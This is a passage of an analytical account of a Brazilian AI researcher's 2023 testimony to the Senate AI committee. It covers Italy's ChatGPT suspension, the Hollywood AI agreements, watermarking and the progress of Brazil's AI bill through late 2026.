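Events so far only partly support him. In October 2023 a robotaxi from the American company Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had struck, and California suspended the company's driverless permits. General Motors stopped funding the service the following year. The accident did more damage than Finger's comparison with ordinary cars would suggest, partly because regulators also objected to how Cruise had reported it. Yet competitors kept expanding, and no third AI winter has come. Many people seem willing to use AI even though they fear it. In Finger's examples the danger comes from criminals, and the chapter does not discuss AI escaping human control.

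Finger introduces disinformation with a harmless fake, an interactive video of Salvador Dalí that the Dalí Museum in Florida announced in May 2019. The video answers visitors' questions and takes selfies with them. Finger attributes the moving likeness to adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Each improves by competing with the other, until the fakes become hard to spot. He saw at once that the same method could be used for political forgery, and noted that Facebook was working on detection before the 2020 US election. He later raised the subject of fake video with senators.

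Language models have since made fake text easy to produce as well. In *Sistema identifica no computador fake news produzidas por inteligência artificial*, Bernardes (2026) reported in October on a system that recognises AI-written fake news. It distinguished texts well in laboratory tests and could be used on Portuguese. Laboratory results are a weak guide, because a forger can rewrite a text until the system no longer flags it, much as the first network in Finger's example learns from the second. Detecting AI writing also doesn't show whether a story is true, since people write false stories by hand and honest reporters use chatbots.

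Finger concludes that the field of AI must deal with the problems AI creates, and that its professionals should learn to guard against misuse as part of their training. He also mentions the view that the real problem is psychological and educational, since people forward whatever they receive without thinking. This view has some merit, but he doesn't think it excuses his own profession.

The hardest case for that remedy is an example he takes from the American mathematician Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). An employer breaks ties between job applicants by looking at their debt records, which favours people from stable economic backgrounds and has little to do with whether they can do the job. A program trained on such decisions would repeat the bias and could amplify it. The rejected applicant has no say in whether the employer uses the program, unlike a nervous passenger,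 who can refuse to get into a self-driving car. Finger expected public fear to punish reckless uses of AI, but it doesn't protect this applicant, and better-trained engineers help only if the employer wants a fair result. The chapter doesn't propose a law.

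## What did he advise the Senate, and what happened to the AI bill?

On 19 October 2023 Finger had ten minutes, by video link, to advise the Senate AI committee on regulation. He told the senators that banning AI doesn't help and that they should study cases where people had agreed on rules for using it. The Senate passed the AI bill fourteen months later. By late November 2026 the Chamber of Deputies had still not passed it.

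### The bill the senators were examining

The Chamber had already passed an earlier AI bill, PL 21/2020, and in 2022 the Senate set up a committee of jurists to improve on it. The jurists' draft became the AI bill when Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it in 2023. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor and the jurists' former rapporteur, explained the bill at a hearing two days before Finger spoke, transcribed in Senado Federal's *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023).

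The bill combines rights for people with duties that increase with risk. Mendes contrasted a spam filter, which can do little harm, with facial recognition, which can put someone in prison. She cited a survey in which 90% of the people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil were Black.

Under the bill, if a bank used AI to refuse a loan, the applicant would have the right to know that she is dealing with an AI system, to learn the criteria, to contest the decision and to have a person take part in it. The bank would have to document the system, check its accuracy and manage its data properly. One authority would coordinate enforcement, and existing regulators would supervise their own sectors. The bill would also ban a few uses, such as public authorities scoring citizens.

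### Did Italy's ban fail?

The committee's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, had read out public comments, including one that called prohibition a mistake, and Finger began with that subject. He called Italy's ban on ChatGPT a tremendous failure that the country had already reversed, according to the official transcript, Senado Federal's *7ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). He later summed up his message as "proibir não adianta" (banning does not help).

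On 30 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, a narrower measure than a ban on the program. OpenAI responded by blocking access from the country. The authority objected that OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data and had no clear legal basis for collecting so much of it for training. It also objected to false statements about real people and to the lack of an age check. On 11 April it published its conditions for lifting the order.

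ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks. By then OpenAI had published an explanation of how it used personal data in training and had given Europeans a form for objecting to this use. People could also ask OpenAI to delete false information about them, although the company said it couldn't yet correct such errors. Returning users had to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent, and new users had to enter a date of birth, but children could still lie about their age.

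Finger was right that the block didn't keep Italians away from the technology. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that the use of tools for getting around such blocks rose. The output of Italian programmers fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. But the authority wanted changes from OpenAI, and it got several within a month. Italy is therefore a fairly good example of a temporary suspension with conditions attached, rather than of a failure.

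The example also has little bearing on the bill's bans, which apply to particular uses of AI. Although a student can reach a blocked chatbot through a foreign server, a city government would find it much harder to hide a system that scores its residents.

### The Hollywood agreement

Finger's preferred model was the deal that ended the Hollywood writers' strike in September 2023. He considered it the first negotiation over pay or working conditions with technology at the forefront, but dockworkers on the American west coast had already negotiated over mechanisation in 1960. The Hollywood deal was still an early and prominent agreement about generative AI.

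He explained the deal through copyright. Studios want to own their scripts, but a text generated entirely by AI gets no copyright in the United States, so they have a reason to keep human writers. Most of his summary agrees with the text of the deal:

| Finger's summary | The writers' agreement of 2023 |
|---|---|
| Writers may use AI | They may if the studio consents, and they must follow its policies. The studio cannot force them to use it. |
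| Studios may give writers an AI draft to develop | They may, but they must disclose that AI produced it. |
| Writers receive pay for the AI draft as if they had written it | Broadly right. The studio cannot use the draft as a reason to pay less. |
| Studios may not use old scripts to generate new ones | The agreement has no such ban. The union reserved the right to argue that training AI on writers' work is unlawful. |

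If a studio has a program write a heist film and then hires a writer to fix it, the agreement requires the studio to pay her at least the minimum for a screenplay. A rewrite normally costs less than a new screenplay, so the studio could otherwise save money by calling her work a rewrite.

Finger's mistake about old scripts matters more than the others because he treated a question as settled when the two sides had left it open. He said that a script typed into a system such as ChatGPT becomes public and that its owner could nearly lose the copyright. Uploading a script can compromise its confidentiality, but it doesn't publish the text or end the copyright. Studios usually own the scripts they commission, so copyright alone wouldn't stop them from reusing those scripts.

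It is also unclear how far the model extends beyond Hollywood. The writers had a union and stayed on strike for almost five months. The job applicant in Finger's earlier chapter, whom a program rejects because of her debts, has no such power over the employer. André Lucas Fernandes, a lawyer who directs the digital-rights institute IP.rec, told the same hearing that the systems that matter are those that rank people, grant credit, set prices or profile schoolchildren. Few of the people these systems affect can bargain over their use, which is a good reason to have a law.

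### Faces and dubbed speech

Finger acknowledged that the writers could build on existing copyright law and that the rules for images were much less clear. Hollywood's actors were still on strike when he spoke. He warned that software could already scan a person's face and make it say things the person had never said, with results that were impressive if not yet wonderful. He asked whether an actor who makes a film in English should get paid when the studio changes the actor's mouth movements and voice to Portuguese.

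The actors' union and the studios reached a deal on 8 November 2023, and the members ratified it in December. The deal generally requires studios to get an actor's consent to create and use a digital replica, and it sets rules on payment. But it lets them adjust an actor's lips and voice to a foreign language without separate consent, so the studios largely got their way on the example Finger gave. The deal doesn't protect people outside the union's productions, including most Brazilian actors.

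### Would watermarks help?

Finger wanted AI companies to try harder to watermark the images and videos their systems generate. A watermark can be a visible label or a faint pattern in the pixels that a program can detect. With watermarks, anyone could check which program had made a video and ignore any video whose origin they couldn't establish. He said the technology needed more work to make this easy, and he didn't specifically ask for a law requiring watermarks.

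Gustavo Zaniboni spoke last, for govDADOS, an association concerned with personal data in the public sector. He said watermarks would not help. He argued that a fake photograph used to take a professional some time, but now anyone can make one with a one-sentence prompt. He compared this to the arrival of cars, which brought traffic accidents. He said scammers were already cloning a son's voice to ask his mother for money on WhatsApp, and he didn't think AI regulation would solve that.

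Zaniboni's objection is strong in the case of forgers, who can choose a program that adds no watermark or try to remove one. But a watermark can still identify the output of companies that cooperate, which probably includes many casual fakes. Finger's advice about unmarked videos is the weaker part of his proposal. Most genuine videos have no watermark either, so anyone who followed the advice would have to ignore much real footage.

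### Illness in an old recording

Finger's most original point came from his research on detecting respiratory illness from the voice. He told the senators that a phone could help assess someone's health on a hospital ward in São Paulo or on a boat on the Tapajós river. He then asked them to imagine someone analysing the recording of the hearing twenty years later and announcing which diseases he'd had. He asked whether the law should allow this if he had never authorised it, or if he were dead.

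A speaker can't know what future software will be able to infer, so a person who agrees to appear on video today may be disclosing a medical condition that nobody can yet detect. Brazil's data protection law gives special protection to health data, so an employer who screened job interviews for illness would need a legal basis. Brazil's data protection authority concluded in 2023 that the law doesn't apply to dead people's data, although close relatives can defend a dead person's image under the Civil Code.

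Finger said society shouldn't permit certain uses of such analysis outside medical treatment. Since he wanted some prohibitions, "banning does not help" is best read as a warning against banning AI as a whole.

### What the other witnesses added

Speaking just before Finger, Nina da Hora, a computer scientist who directs the Instituto da Hora, called it misinformation to say that the proposed regulation could paralyse scientific and technological development. Finger hadn't said this, and his examples are compatible with her view. André de Carvalho, speaking for the Brazilian Computer Society, feared that Brazil might end up with excellent regulation and no important role in AI. Fernandes argued that a clear law would make innovation more predictable, and that good developers already document their work.

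Finger didn't discuss any article of the bill. The agenda covered AI in general, but Fernandes recalled that Gomes had asked witnesses to engage with the text, and Fernandes did so. He thought Article 27 created strict liability, meaning that a victim has to prove that a system caused the harm but not that anyone was careless. He favoured this, but warned that the exceptions in Article 28 could make it ineffective in practice. One of them excused a company if a third party was entirely to blame. For example, if a diagnostic tool misread a scan, the hospital might blame the software company, which might blame the maker of the underlying model.

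Fernandes and Zaniboni both objected that the bill recognised only suppliers and operators of AI. Zaniboni pointed out that one company may train a general model, another refine it and a third build the application. He also thought it impossible to explain a neural network's individual decisions. His example was a simple network that read 97.7% of handwritten digits correctly but misread an obvious six for reasons he couldn't explain. Finger's proofs with Preto about small networks only partly answer this objection, since they wouldn't explain why the network misread the six.

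Fernando Malerbi of the Brazilian Diabetes Society wanted proof that medical algorithms work in populations other than the one they were developed on. Finger's voice networks failed such a test the following year.

### What the Senate approved

The Senate AI committee approved a rewritten bill on 5 December 2024, after almost 200 amendments and a deal between the parties, as Brasil de Fato (2024) reported. The full Senate passed it on 10 December. The official history, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists four senators against it (Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta), although Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) called the vote unanimous.

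The approved text covers much of the ground in Finger's testimony, which doesn't mean that he influenced it:

| Subject | Finger in October 2023 | The text of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | Simply banning AI does not work | Bans listed uses, including social scoring by public authorities, and restricts live facial recognition in public places |
| Copyright | The writers' agreement is a good model | Developers must disclose which protected works they use and pay for commercial use; rights holders may refuse |
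| AI-made content | Companies should do more to add watermarks | Synthetic content must have an identifier of its origin, as far as the technology allows |
| Faces and voices | The law leaves many rights unclear | AI systems must respect the rights over image and voice in existing law |
| Health | Some uses of voice analysis should not be allowed | Diagnostic tools are high-risk if they could seriously endanger patients; there is no specific rule on old recordings |

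The bill goes further on copyright than the writers' agreement because it deals directly with training. Caldero (2026) confirmed in November, in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, that developers would have to pay rights holders. The bill makes an exception for research institutions that analyse texts without commercial aims. This could let Finger's colleagues study newspapers that they can't yet include in Carolina, but it isn't clear that they could republish whole articles in an open corpus.

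The rule on synthetic content legally requires companies to do what Finger wanted, but Zaniboni's objection still applies to forgers who ignore it. The rule on faces and voices mostly refers to laws that Finger had found unclear, so it doesn't settle whether an actor gets paid for altered speech. Finger's question about old recordings also remains open.

The approved text did more to address some of the other witnesses' concerns. It has three roles (developer, distributor and the organisation that deploys the system) instead of two. It also excludes simple identity checks from its high-risk biometric category, which resolves Zaniboni's complaint that a rule on biometrics might cover unlocking a phone. It did less to address Fernandes's concerns. The bill no longer creates its own strict liability rule for high-risk AI, although strict liability still applies to many consumer cases under existing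 law.

### Stuck in the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. A special committee took it up, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025). Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted twelve public hearings between 20 May and 30 September. The government also proposed a companion bill to create a national system for regulating AI.

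In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote. Ribeiro was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, and Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate first, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. An agreement mattered because any changes the Chamber makes have to go back to the senators. By July Congress had put the vote off until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) noted that companies meanwhile had to comply with the electoral court's strict requirements. On 1 October the bill had 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

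Leitão (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, that the bill was still stalled. He attributed the delay to a well-organised group of deputies aligned with the technology platforms, who say they are defending free expression. The same group had held up a bill on competition in digital markets, but the Chamber had passed it by 3 December, when the Câmara dos Deputados published *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*. So the group can lose once Motta calls a vote. The two houses also haven't agreed on a text for the AI bill. The bill should at least survive the change of Congress in February 2027, since the Chamber's rules don't shelve bills that come from the Senate.
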